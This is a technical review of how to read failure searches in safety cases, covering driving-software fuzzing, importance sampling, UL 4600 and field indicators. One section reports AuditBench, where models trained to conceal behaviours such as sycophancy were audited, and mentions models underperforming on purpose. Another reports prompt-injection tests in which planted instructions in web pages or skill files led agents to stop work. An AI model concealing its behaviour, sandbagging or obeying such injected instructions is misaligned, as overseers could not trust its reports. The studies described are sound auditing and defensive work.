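*Decictor* (2024) compares seven existing tools on the same six driving scenarios, with ten repetitions each, and counts how many cases of poor decision-making by the driving software each tool found. The averages for all six scenarios together ranged from 1.8 to 17.2, and the best tool differed from one scenario to the next. DriveFuzz averaged 5.8 cases in the second scenario and 1.5 in the fifth, whereas SAMOTA averaged 0.4 and 7.2.

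In the third scenario, none of the seven tools found a failure in any of the seventy campaigns. Several of these tools are designed to cause collisions, so they may have little power to find poor decisions that do not end in one. Without a control showing that the tools can find such decisions, these results are weak evidence that the scenario contains none, even though they would look persuasive in a safety case.

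### How often searches find planted behaviours in language models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive measurement for language models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattering the user and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

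| Search | Runs that found the behaviour | Lowest possible chance that the behaviour is present after one miss, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, all models | 35.5% | 39% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 30% |
| Average across tools, easiest type of model | 51.3% | 33% |
| Average across tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% | 44% |

The best tool had a helper model write many text openings for the tested model to continue. The behaviour was easiest to find in models that had learned it from documents describing it, and hardest in models that had learned it from example conversations and then had a stronger form of training against confessing.

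Success also varied widely between behaviours, so repeating a search would often miss the same behaviour again. With chat alone, the investigating model found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. It found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the best tool.

The figures may be too optimistic for a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually in ordinary training. The investigating model also always submits ten guesses, even if nine or all ten are wrong. In a real audit, someone would have to check each guess before calling the search empty, and AuditBench does not measure how reliably people could do that. But the investigating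 model was small and had a limited budget, and a stronger one might do better.

Human teams have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, and another in which seeing only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those underperforming on purpose.

### An empty search of browser agents

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports a search that found nothing. Saban placed malicious instructions on web pages and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 carry out tasks there. None of the 140 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 2.6%. They shared templates and tasks, so the real limit is higher, and it applies only to handwritten attacks of this kind.

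As a control, Saban points out that the same set-up detected successful attacks on older models, at rates of 6.2% and 6.9%. All of these attacks persuaded the model to stop working, for instance by telling it that the task was complete. This shows that the detector works for attacks of this type, but not that it would detect stolen data or unauthorised actions. Saban had planned a better control, an older Claude model that other researchers had attacked successfully, but Anthropic retired it before the test.

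Saban also tried an automated attacker, which changed a string of random text after each attempt and kept the version with the highest score. It failed in all 100 attempts, but it had only five tries per combination of task and attack. A success scored 1 and anything else scored 0, with no partial credit for near misses, so the attacker was in effect guessing at random. Saban therefore does not conclude that stronger automated attackers would fail.

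The same two models resisted attacks much less often in programming tasks, where the attacker hid instructions in files that the models load to learn a skill. The most successful attacks worked in 40 of 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. The browser result was correct for the space that Saban searched, but a general claim that these models resist hidden instructions would have been false.

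### Searches that come with a guarantee

According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a search for failures should run until it finds one or has covered the space sufficiently. A search that stops because its budget is exhausted may have done neither. Some methods do attach a guarantee to an empty result:

| Method | What an empty result guarantees | Main assumption |
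|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The failing share of the space is below a limit, at a stated confidence | Independent tests from a fixed distribution |
| Grid | No failing region is as large as a cell in every dimension | The tests include every grid point |
| Reachability analysis | The system cannot enter an unsafe state within a set time | An accurate mathematical model of the system |
| Part-X | The share of the space wrongly labelled safe is probably small | A statistical model that fits the system's behaviour |

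Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, set out to determine what engineers may conclude when an adaptive search finds nothing. Their algorithm needs a score that is positive when the system meets its requirement and negative when it does not, such as the gap to a pedestrian minus a required minimum. It then works as follows:

1. It runs tests in the whole space and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untested points and how uncertain each prediction is.
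2. If even the pessimistic predictions in a region are above zero, it labels the region safe. If even the optimistic ones are below zero, it labels the region failing.
3. It cuts every other region into smaller ones and tests those, concentrating on points where it expects low scores.
4. It keeps testing the labelled regions as well, and withdraws a label if new results contradict it.
5. It stops when it has labelled everything, when the remaining regions reach a minimum size, or when the budget runs out.

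The output is a map of safe, failing and undecided regions, with an estimate of the failing share and a probabilistic upper limit on the share wrongly labelled safe. Readers can therefore tell a search that found no failures but left 30% of the space undecided from one that left only 1% undecided.

The proof assumes that the space is bounded, that the score is bounded and varies smoothly within each of several pieces of the space, and that the first tests in a region produce a model that passes a standard check of its predictions. It also assumes that some settings of the Gaussian process are known, though engineers normally have to estimate them from the tests. Smoothness is plausible for the gap between two cars, but much less so for an image classifier that fails on one odd combination of pixels, where the model would not show a narrow dip in the score between tested points.

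Pedrielli and colleagues demonstrated Part-X on mathematical test functions and a simulated F-16 fighter. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that Part-X found the failure in all ten runs on five of the six car-following requirements, but lists no result for it on the difficult fourth requirement.

A developer can also apply Part-X to tests that another search has already run. Part-X then divides the space without adding tests and leaves regions with too few tests undecided. Red-teamers of language models cannot yet do the same with their prompts, because they have no accepted way to arrange prompts in a space where nearby points get similar scores. Random sampling does work for prompts, since it needs only a fixed distribution and a reliable grader, but its guarantee covers only prompts from that distribution.

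## From found failures to a failure rate

When a search does find failures, its log contains a figure that looks like a failure rate: the number of failed runs divided by the number of all runs. This share depends heavily on how the search chose its tests. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulated cut-ins. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position, and chose the errors in three ways:

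| How the errors were chosen | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from an assumed model of sensor noise | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling, which learns to generate varied failures | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing, which learns to cause likely failures | 300 | 94.6% |

The truck's software and the manoeuvre were the same each time. Even the settings of a single search method affect the share of collisions. In trial runs of adaptive stress testing, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut that share from 96% to 3%.

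To turn such a share into a failure rate, the developer needs the exposure distribution and a correction for how the search chose its tests.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling provides this correction. Let *p(x)* be the probability that scenario *x* occurs in real use, as before, and *q(x)* the probability that the search picks it. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The probability of failure is the total of *p(x)* over all scenarios in which the system fails.
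2. Multiplying and dividing by *q(x)* changes nothing, so each term in the total can also be written as *q(x)* × [*p(x)* / *q(x)*].
3. A total in which every term is multiplied by *q(x)* is an average over tests drawn from *q*. The developer can therefore estimate it by running *n* such tests, giving each failed test the weight *p(x)* / *q(x)* and each passed test zero, and dividing the sum by *n*.

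A scenario that the search picks a thousand times too often thus counts for a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the emergency braking system brakes without cause when the sun is low behind a road sign, which happens at 1 in 100,000 signs the car passes. A search makes 1,000 runs, and 500 of them hit such signs. If the search picks among these signs in the same proportions as traffic does, each hit has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. The 500 weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives the true rate of 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. The uncorrected share of 50% is 50,000 times too high.

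The standard error of this estimate is about 3%. Random sampling from ordinary traffic would need about 100 million runs to be as precise, so the search appears to have cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 100,000.

### A region that the search never visits

Suppose the car also brakes for signs carried on lorries, which make up 1 in 10,000 of the signs it passes. The optimiser found its first near misses in low sun and never tested a sign on a lorry.

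| | Low sun only | Low sun and lorries |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of failure per sign | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |
| Failed runs out of 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each failed run | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Estimate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Apparent standard error | 3% | 3% |

The estimate is now 11 times too low, but the data, the small standard error and the apparent speed-up are all unchanged. A large reported speed-up therefore does not show that an estimate is right.

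One standard check does not help either. If the search can reach everything that occurs in traffic, the weights of all runs, passed and failed, should average 1. Without the lorries, they average 0.9999. The average over 1,000 runs varies randomly by about 0.03, so the developer would need hundreds of millions of runs to detect the difference.

de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, state the condition that the search violated: *q(x)* must be above zero wherever a failure can occur in use. If it is, the estimate is right on average, but a single estimate may still be far off. Suppose the search picks a lorry once in 10,000 runs. Such a run has a weight of 1, which is 50,000 times the weight of a low-sun run. In a campaign of 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that no lorry appears and the estimate is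 11 times too low. If one does appear, the estimate jumps to about nine times the true value.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) calls this danger the under-estimation peril. Its method, also described in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), trains a neural network to recognise the failing part of the space and then uses the network to guide sampling. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability, which is tight if the network is good. A poor network makes the bound much too high but still correct, and overestimating the failure probability is safer than underestimating it.

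A simpler precaution is to add random draws from ordinary traffic. A sample of 30,000 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one lorry sign. But to bound the rate of failures the search missed at 1 in 100,000 signs, the developer would need about 300,000 draws without a failure outside the low-sun region, which would cancel most of the apparent saving in tests. Importance sampling therefore saves many tests mainly when the developer has other reasons to believe the search found every important region.

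### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, the method that made the truck collide in 94.6% of runs, searches for the most likely way a system can fail. At each moment of a simulated drive, a learning program picks a disturbance, such as an error in a measured position. The simulator then returns how likely that disturbance was and whether the system failed (*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, 2020). Warner and colleagues rewarded the program with the logarithm of each disturbance's probability and penalised it if the drive ended without a collision. The penalty was larger the further the truck stayed from the other vehicle. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program gets the highest reward by finding a likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision.

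The result is a failure path, a complete sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. Calculating a failure rate would require the total probability of all such paths. Suppose the low-sun failure can happen along only one path, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, while the lorry failure can happen along 10,000 paths, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. A perfect search for the most likely path would return the low-sun failure, even though the lorry failure is ten times as likely overall.

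The search may not find the most likely path either. The collisions that adaptive stress testing found for the truck were on average much less likely than those found by diffusion-based sampling, and they tended to follow a single pattern. The learning program also added position errors to the right, although only errors to the left helped cause the collision.

Failure paths can still help a safety argument. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports on a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The researchers found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them to the developers. They also searched for cases in which ACAS X did worse than the existing system, TCAS. The failures and the comparison with TCAS both contributed to the certification case that the aviation standards body RTCA accepted, and neither required a failure rate.

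The truck study does put an upper limit on one failure rate. None of its 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, so the probability of a collision per cut-in is below 0.15% at 95% confidence, under the assumed noise model. Warner and colleagues did not measure real sensor noise. They treat their model as an upper bound because, they argue, a sensor that meets its specification will have errors no larger than the model's. But the model treats errors at successive moments as independent. A sensor mounted slightly crooked would err in the same direction throughout, and the collisions the study did find required a bias to the left. The model may therefore greatly underestimate how often a real sensor produces such a sequence of errors, even if it does not understate the size of any single error.

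### From recorded traffic to injuries per hour

Researchers were using importance sampling to test automated vehicles by 2016, under the name "accelerated evaluation". The draft of ISO 21448 discusses it in Annex C.5 as a way to reduce simulation, but, as de Gelder and colleagues point out, gives no method for calculating a risk with it. Their 2021 study did so for an adaptive cruise control with a human driver as backup:

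1. Twenty drivers covered a 50 km route six times each. The 63 hours of recordings contained 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 per hour, as well as 1,300 cases of a vehicle ahead slowing down and 291 of the car approaching a slower vehicle.
2. The researchers estimated an exposure distribution for each kind of scenario by spreading a small bell curve around each recorded case and adding up the curves.
3. They simulated 10,000 random scenarios of each kind and picked out the 200 with the shortest time to collision.
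4. They built a new sampling distribution around these 200, drew further scenarios from it and weighted the results.
5. They multiplied each collision by the probability of at least a moderate injury at that impact speed, and the average by the number of scenarios per hour.

The result was 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour for cut-ins, or one in about 57,000 hours, and one in 175,000 hours for a vehicle ahead slowing down. The bell curves never fall to zero, so the sampling distribution meets the condition on *q(x)*. But a dangerous region far from the 200 cases would still get very few runs, each with a very large weight.

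The exposure distribution is a weaker point. The cut-in result implies an injury in about 4 of every million cut-ins, but the researchers recorded only 297 cut-ins. The probability of the most dangerous ones therefore depends largely on how widely the researchers spread the bell curves. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios* (de Gelder, 2022) proposes a measure of whether a developer has collected enough data, based on the expected squared error of the estimated distribution. Common scenarios contribute most of this error, so the distribution can score well and still be wrong by a factor of ten for the rare scenarios where the car fails, which would make the failure rate wrong by the same factor.

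Triggering conditions need exposure data too. When the researchers limited the car's braking, as an icy road might, the risk from a vehicle ahead slowing down rose about fiftyfold. That higher risk is calculated as if braking were always limited, so the developer would have to multiply it by the share of driving in which braking is limited. This is valid only if people drive the same way on ice as on a dry road.

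De Gelder and colleagues present their simulation as a proof of concept, with simple models of the car and driver. They say a release decision would require evidence that the simulator is accurate. Their recordings came from a single route in daylight and good weather.

### What newer work has changed

The most direct progress since 2025 has been in the systems tested. According to Warner and colleagues, earlier demonstrations of their two search methods used simple academic driving models. In their own comparison, one of these models collided in 40% of random runs. Finding failures in a commercial planner is much harder, but their study measured only how well the methods find failures, and they have not yet examined the gap between simulation and reality.

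Practitioners already use some methods that estimate a failure rate. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that involved people from industry, recommends one called subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If the gap between two cars falls below 4 m in a tenth of runs, below 2 m in a tenth of those, and so on through five steps, the last being a collision, the probability of a collision is 1 in 100,000. A few thousand runs may be enough to estimate all five steps. The practitioners said they used similar techniques, but that scenarios with many parameters remained a major obstacle. Subset simulation can also miss a region of scenarios if the failures there do not begin with a small gap.

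Newer sampling methods partly address the missing-region problem. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines several sampling distributions so the search can cover separate failure regions at once. It gave accurate estimates for probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, though on numerical examples rather than driving. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) guarantees a limit on the random error in an estimate from a limited number of samples, but the developer still has to ensure that the samples can reach every failure.

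None of this has yet replaced test driving. Betschinske and colleagues found many simulation studies that use importance sampling, but no published attempt to use it to reduce the distance that test cars must drive. They also warn that failures may be common on a route without the route causing them.

For language models, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to a model's answers. The weights are easier to obtain here because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it can give to a prompt. The model cannot provide the probability of the prompt, so *SCARCE* (2026) starts from an assumed share of adversarial users and estimates how often the model breaks its safety policy per turn of conversation. If attackers succeed in 1 of every 10,000 of their turns and account for 1% of all turns, they cause one violation per million turns.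 If they account for 10%, the same model's violation rate is ten times as high.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Importance sampling covers only regions that the tests reach, but the pattern of discoveries can also provide evidence about what remains. *STADS* uses Good–Turing estimation, which estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If a randomly chosen test had been run last, it would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other test had revealed that kind. The chance of choosing such a test is exactly this ratio.

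The method can distinguish Koopman's two imaginary cars after their billion test miles. In the car with 100 possible surprises, almost certainly none turns up exactly once, so the estimated rate of new surprises is close to zero. In the car with 100,000, about 990 turn up exactly once, so the estimate is one new surprise every 1.01 million miles, which matches the true rate. The developer can calculate these estimates without knowing how many surprises exist.

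This works because both cars drive in the same kind of traffic throughout the test. With software, one test can reach many new parts of a program at once, which inflates the estimate. In an example from Lee and Böhme, a single test reaches 23 parts and the estimated probability is 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached something no other test did, which reduced the typical error to about a fifth when the testing method stayed fixed. The result was still roughly 40 to 350 times too high as an estimate of the chance of finding a bug, because most newly reached code contains no bug.

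Adaptive search causes the more serious problem of underestimated risk. In 2018, *STADS* reported that the estimators worked reasonably well on an adaptive fuzzer, but Böhme and colleagues revised that conclusion three years later. Correcting for the problem can also make estimates too high. Lee and Böhme's estimates for adaptive fuzzers were too high partly because their method assigns a 50% chance of a discovery to each promising input that the fuzzer has saved but not yet varied.

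In the cut-in example, the search found about 600 late-braking failures and would have no kind of failure seen only once. The estimated chance of a new discovery would therefore be zero, even though the search hasn't found the slow-drift failure. Even with a perfect correction for adaptation, the estimate would only predict what the search will find next. To predict what drivers will meet, the developer needs tests drawn from real use or weighted to match it.

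### When the result can count as a number

A developer can compare a searched result with an acceptance criterion if five conditions hold:

- **Exposure:** data from the operational design domain support the probabilities of the failing scenarios, and the final figure allows for errors in them.
- **Selection:** the developer knows the probability with which the search picked each test. An optimiser that always runs the most promising scenario has no such probabilities. The developer can use its findings to build a sampling distribution, fix that distribution, and draw a fresh set of tests for the estimate.
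- **Reach:** the tests can reach every region where failures occur in use, and random draws or a proven bound limit what they missed.
- **Fidelity:** the real system fails about as often in these scenarios as the simulated one.
- **Units:** the figure is an upper confidence limit, expressed per kilometre or per hour like the criterion.

If the reach condition is the only one missing, the result still estimates part of the risk, and it can show that a system is not safe enough. Suppose the car passes ten signs per kilometre. The low-sun failures alone would cause one needless braking event every 10,000 km, ten times the limit of one per 100,000 km from the earlier example. The developer does not need to find the lorries to know that the car misses the target.

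Showing that the repaired car meets the target is harder, because the limit now has to cover every kind of sign. One event per 100,000 km corresponds to one per million signs, and showing a rate that low takes about 3 million random draws without a failure. At the speed of the random truck simulations, about 47 seconds each, this would take four and a half years on one processor. Spread over many processors at the same hourly price, it would cost about $47,000. For a target of this size, a developer may therefore do better to use the search to find failures and plain random sampling to estimate the rate.

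## How a UL 4600 safety case uses test results and field data

Even a well-founded failure rate supports a safety case only if the developer connects it to a claim. UL 4600 has rules for making and checking these connections, but the developer sets the target. When Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition, it stated that the standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*) that UL 4600 standardises the safety case rather than the product.

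*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) quotes clause 1.2.3 of UL 4600, which describes the standard's content as criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. The standard requires some specific documents, such as a hazard log, but Underwriters Laboratories accepts any reasonable method of finding the hazards to log. A developer can therefore use an optimiser to find hazards for the log, as long as the safety case explains what happened to each entry.

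The definitions also let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600 defines a vehicle as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and a risk as acceptable if it is low enough to achieve the overall risk set in the same safety case. A developer who sets a weak target could meet both definitions. One partial safeguard is prompt element 6.1.1.3.a, which highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. If a search finds 50 failures and each would injure someone once in 10 million km, each may look tolerable alone, but together they would cause an injury every 200,000 km.

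### Prompt elements

Chapters 5 to 17 consist of numbered clauses, each with a list of prompt elements that developers have to consider. Koopman describes the lists as "Did you think of that?" questions. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. Each element has a level, which determines when a developer may leave it out:

| Level | Permitted deviation |
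|---|---|
| Mandatory | None |
| Required | Only if the element cannot apply to the vehicle, such as an element on machine learning for a vehicle that uses none |
| Highly recommended | Permitted if the developer records a sound reason |
| Recommended | Permitted without a reason |

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists another class of elements, called pitfalls.

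A developer can address an element by excluding it from the operational design domain instead of making the car handle it, but then has to argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. UL (2023) gives the example of a car that is not meant to drive in snow. Snow may still fall without warning during a trip, so the safety case has to show that the car can stop in its lane and will need to do so rarely enough where it operates. If a search finds that the car loses track of pedestrians in snow, the developer therefore needs weather data and a test of the in-lane stop to justify excluding snow.

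### Who checks the safety case

The assessment rules have changed since the voting draft. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that under the first edition, the development team judged the technical content, and an independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable. Koopman's *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2* (2022) reports that the second edition gave the assessor a more substantive role that includes examining the technical content.

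To assess the substance of a claim that cites a search, an assessor has to ask whether the search could have found the failure that the claim rules out. A traceability audit can confirm only that the claim cites the search and that the search log exists.

The assessor must be independent of the development team but may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to hire an outside firm. Developers need not publish the safety case or even announce that they conform to the standard, and they receive no certificate for conforming. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell how much weight an assessor gave to a search.

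### Tests, simulators and surprises

No single chapter of UL 4600 is about search-based testing. The relevant material is spread over several places:

| Subject | Location | What it means for a developer who uses search |
|---|---|---|
| Test coverage | Chapter 12, on verification, validation and test | The developer has to argue that the tests reached enough of the operational design domain |
| Simulation | Item (d) of the 2023 edition's list of matters in scope | The safety case has to address imprecise, inaccurate or incomplete simulation models |
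| Tools | Chapter 13, on tools and on bought-in or older components | A defect in the simulator, the optimiser or the failure detector could hide a failure |
| Perception and machine learning | Sections 8.3 to 8.5 | Rates of missed and falsely detected objects have to accompany any list of failures |
| Unknowns and surprises | The non-exhaustive prompt lists, and chapter 16 on metrics | The developer has to add hazards that the lists omit and measure whether claims hold in use |

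*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that clause 8.4.1 of the UL 4600 voting draft requires developers to support a claim that perception works acceptably with at least two metrics, the false negative rate (objects the system misses) and the false positive rate (objects it detects that are not there). The clause sets no limit for either rate and prescribes no test. Developers cannot get these rates from an optimiser's log without correcting for how the optimiser chose the tests, so a search can only supplement the evidence the clause requires.

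The 2023 edition also covers the effects of biased data used for training, testing or validation. A search log is biased by design. If engineers retrain a detector on failures from a search and then test it on those failures, the safety case should not present the result as an independent test. Koopman and Wagner call training on safety validation data a known bad practice that may still happen by accident.

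Clause 5.4.3 concerns evidence about behaviour that is difficult to reproduce. Some driving software plans its route partly at random, so the same scenario may end in a collision once and then pass ten times, and a developer might dismiss the collision. Prompt element 5.4.3.2 requires the developer to use field measurements to check whether the evidence about such behaviour is valid.

Clause number 8.4.1 comes from the voting draft, while Ratiu and colleagues took the numbers for chapters 5, 6, 9, 14 and 16 from the 2023 edition. The draft is least reliable on the subjects for which UL lists revisions in the second edition, which are the safety case (section 5), faults, hazards and risks (section 6), sensors and object tracking (both in section 8), and assessment. Chapters 12 and 13 are not in that list, but Koopman describes smaller updates to much of the document, so anyone who cites the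 draft's wording on coverage or tools should compare it with the current text. The third edition mainly added examples about trucks.

### Three uses of a search result

How strongly a search that finds no failures supports a claim depends on its likelihood ratio. A car can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In a 2019 paper excerpted on Koopman's blog, Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of a car that avoids a pedestrian only because its randomised planner happened to choose a path around that spot. They argue that a credible safety case has to show that the car passed each type of test through safe operation, not by chance. A developer who relies on a search could rerun a sample of the passed scenarios several times and check the logs to see whether the car had detected the pedestrian.

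Koopman, Kane and Black also warn that engineers choose test variables according to how people see a scene. For example, a machine-learning system might have learned to use shirt colour to predict whether someone will step into the road, because of accidental patterns in its training data. Engineers would be unlikely to vary shirt colour, so their tests could appear complete without testing for this weakness. An optimiser has the same limitation if engineers choose its parameters.

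A search result can also be counterevidence, a finding that defeats a claim unless the developer answers it. Safety engineers call any reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and some defeaters don't rest on findings. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to review a safety case for the trajectory prediction component of Baidu's Apollo driving system. The model produced the objection that the same operational test logs support two claims, one about design and one about operation, and may not be comprehensive enough for both. The objection is reasonable, but the developer could answer it by showing what the logs contain. A reproducible failure from a search is harder to answer because it shows that the system does something the claim rules out.

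Test results can also feed a safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement with a threshold tied to a claim. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) includes measurements from the design phase as well as from the road. A developer might claim that the hazard log is nearly complete and set a threshold of one new triggering condition per 20 independent search campaigns. If the next 20 campaigns find four, the claim is false and the hazard analysis has to continue. The claim may still be false if they find none, since all the campaigns could miss the same conditions.

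An indicator that counts events per kilometre, by contrast, needs data from representative driving.

### A pedestrian whom the car does not detect

The following invented example shows how one search finding moves through a safety case. A developer wants to claim that a driverless taxi detects pedestrians in time to stop. The claim cannot be that it detects all of them. Werling and colleagues point out that no current perception system can meet a detection requirement with certainty, and that intensive testing will always find violations. If the claim were absolute, the first failure would defeat it permanently. The developer therefore makes two limited claims:

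- **Claim A:** the car detects too late at most 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians who cross in front of it.
- **Claim B:** under no foreseeable condition does it detect more than 1 in 100 too late.

The evidence for claim A is a representative set of 30,000 recorded encounters. The car passed all of them, which is just enough for 95% confidence in the claim. Claim B is meant to protect people for whom the car could perform badly even when its average is good. For this claim, engineers listed 40 conditions, such as dark clothing, wheelchairs and low sun, and tested 300 random variations of each without a miss.

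An optimiser then varies clothing, posture, lighting, weather and carried objects. It finds that at night in the rain, the car does not detect a person holding an open umbrella low against the wind. Engineers repeat the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and the car fails to detect it in 12 of 20 runs.

The finding is counterevidence to claim B, since 60% is far above 1% and people predictably carry umbrellas in the rain. Claim A may still hold. If one pedestrian in 50,000 walks like this at night, the failure accounts for about 12% of the misses that claim A allows. But the developer cannot use this figure to defend claim B, because claim B is meant to limit the risk in each condition, however rare.

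Camera images show that the umbrella hides the head and shoulders, which the detector relies on. The lidar registers an object, but the software brakes only if the camera confirms it. Engineers retrain the detector with new images of people partly hidden by things they carry, and let the lidar alone trigger braking at short range.

The retest needs several parts:

1. The car repeats the 20 track runs, to show that the repair works on the original failure.
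2. Engineers test 300 new random variations of umbrella, posture and rain that they did not use for training. If the car misses none, the failure probability in this condition is below 1% at 95% confidence.
3. They replay the 30,000 recorded encounters through the new software, because the old result for claim A belongs to the old version.
4. They repeat the tests for needless braking. The lidar can now trigger the brakes alone, so spray or exhaust fumes might do so too.
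5. They repeat the search from new starting points, and also run it on the old version to measure how often it finds the umbrella failure.

Even if the car passes the whole retest, the developer should not simply restore claim B. The search showed that the list of 40 conditions lacked a whole category, so the evidence never supported a claim about every foreseeable condition. A more defensible version would claim first that the car meets the 1% limit in each of, say, 46 listed conditions, including umbrellas, large boxes and pushchairs. It would also claim that the list contains nearly all the conditions that matter, which the retest cannot show.

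An SPI can test this second part after release. The fleet could record every pedestrian whom the lidar detects and the camera misses, with a threshold of 1 in 500. If the rate exceeds that, the list is probably missing another condition. The SPI would reveal this gap while the lidar still prevents the collisions, but it cannot detect pedestrians whom both sensors miss.

### What safety performance indicators measure

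The first edition defined SPIs loosely as performance metrics specifically related to safety (16.1.1.6.1). Koopman and Kane found that developers could mistake almost any measurement, such as how smoothly the car corners, for an SPI. They therefore proposed the narrower definition used here, which requires a measured value, a threshold, and a claim that the comparison can support or falsify. According to Ratiu and colleagues, the 2023 edition uses this definition.

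The threshold is necessary because a number alone does not show whether a claim holds. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be harmless in a car with two other good sensors and unacceptable in a car without them.

A developer needs statistics to decide whether a rare event violates a threshold. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. If a fleet has driven 50 million km and its true rate exactly matches the budget, there is a 39% chance of at least one incident, so one incident does not falsify the claim that the rate is within budget. The chance of at least three is only 1.4%, so three incidents would be strong evidence that the rate is too high. The developer has to analyse data from the whole fleet because a single car's record would not show this.

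UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already occurred, from leading indicators, which measure things that tend to precede harm, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. Leading indicators can reveal a problem before three serious incidents occur. A note in the 2023 edition (16.2.2.6.2) rules out relying on lagging indicators alone.

UL 4600 highly recommends, in prompt element 6.5.1.3, that developers use leading metrics to estimate the risk after mitigation, then compare those estimates with lagging results and recalibrate. Field monitoring under Clause 13 of ISO 21448 has a similar purpose. A safety performance indicator (SPI) adds a threshold for a particular claim, so the developer can see which part of the residual risk estimate was wrong.

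The calculation for low sun behind road signs shows why this is useful. The developer estimated that the car meets such a sign at most once per 1,000 km, so it allowed the car to brake needlessly for at most 1 in 100 of them. If the fleet meets 5,000 such signs in its first million kilometres instead of 1,000, the limit falls to 1 in 500. The 368 signs that the car passed before release do not support a limit that strict, so the claim would lack sufficient evidence even if nobody had yet observed needless braking.

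Software updates complicate the comparison, because data from one version may be weak evidence about the next. According to Ratiu and colleagues, the 2023 edition requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration that produced them (9.1.4.6.3) and to consider whether an update also changes the indicators (14.6.2.2).

Ratiu and colleagues also examine how SPIs can fail. A claim can be false even though its indicator stays within the threshold, a large safety case has more claims than anyone can monitor, and the response to a violation may come too late. They propose meta-SPIs, which are indicators of how well the SPIs themselves are working. One is violated when a vehicle-level loss occurs without an earlier violation of a lower-level indicator. Another is violated when violations of the same indicator continue after a repair, as happened with the robotaxis that kept passing stopped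 school buses after attempted fixes. The set is a starting point, and the researchers had not yet tested it on a real fleet.

### Failures that appeared on the road

Recall reports to the US regulator NHTSA describe some hazardous scenarios that remained when driverless cars went into service. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup.

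According to Waymo's recall report of February 2024, the software mispredicted the pickup's motion because of the persistent mismatch between the orientations of the pickup and the tow truck. In SOTIF terms, the mismatch was the triggering condition and the prediction error was the functional insufficiency. Waymo updated its fleet's software between 20 December and 12 January, and the recall covered 444 vehicles.

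Two such collisions within minutes would be extremely unlikely if failures were independent. But every car in the fleet ran the same software, so each one that met the pickup was likely to make the same mistake. An SPI that only compares yearly averages with a threshold would reveal such a failure far too late.

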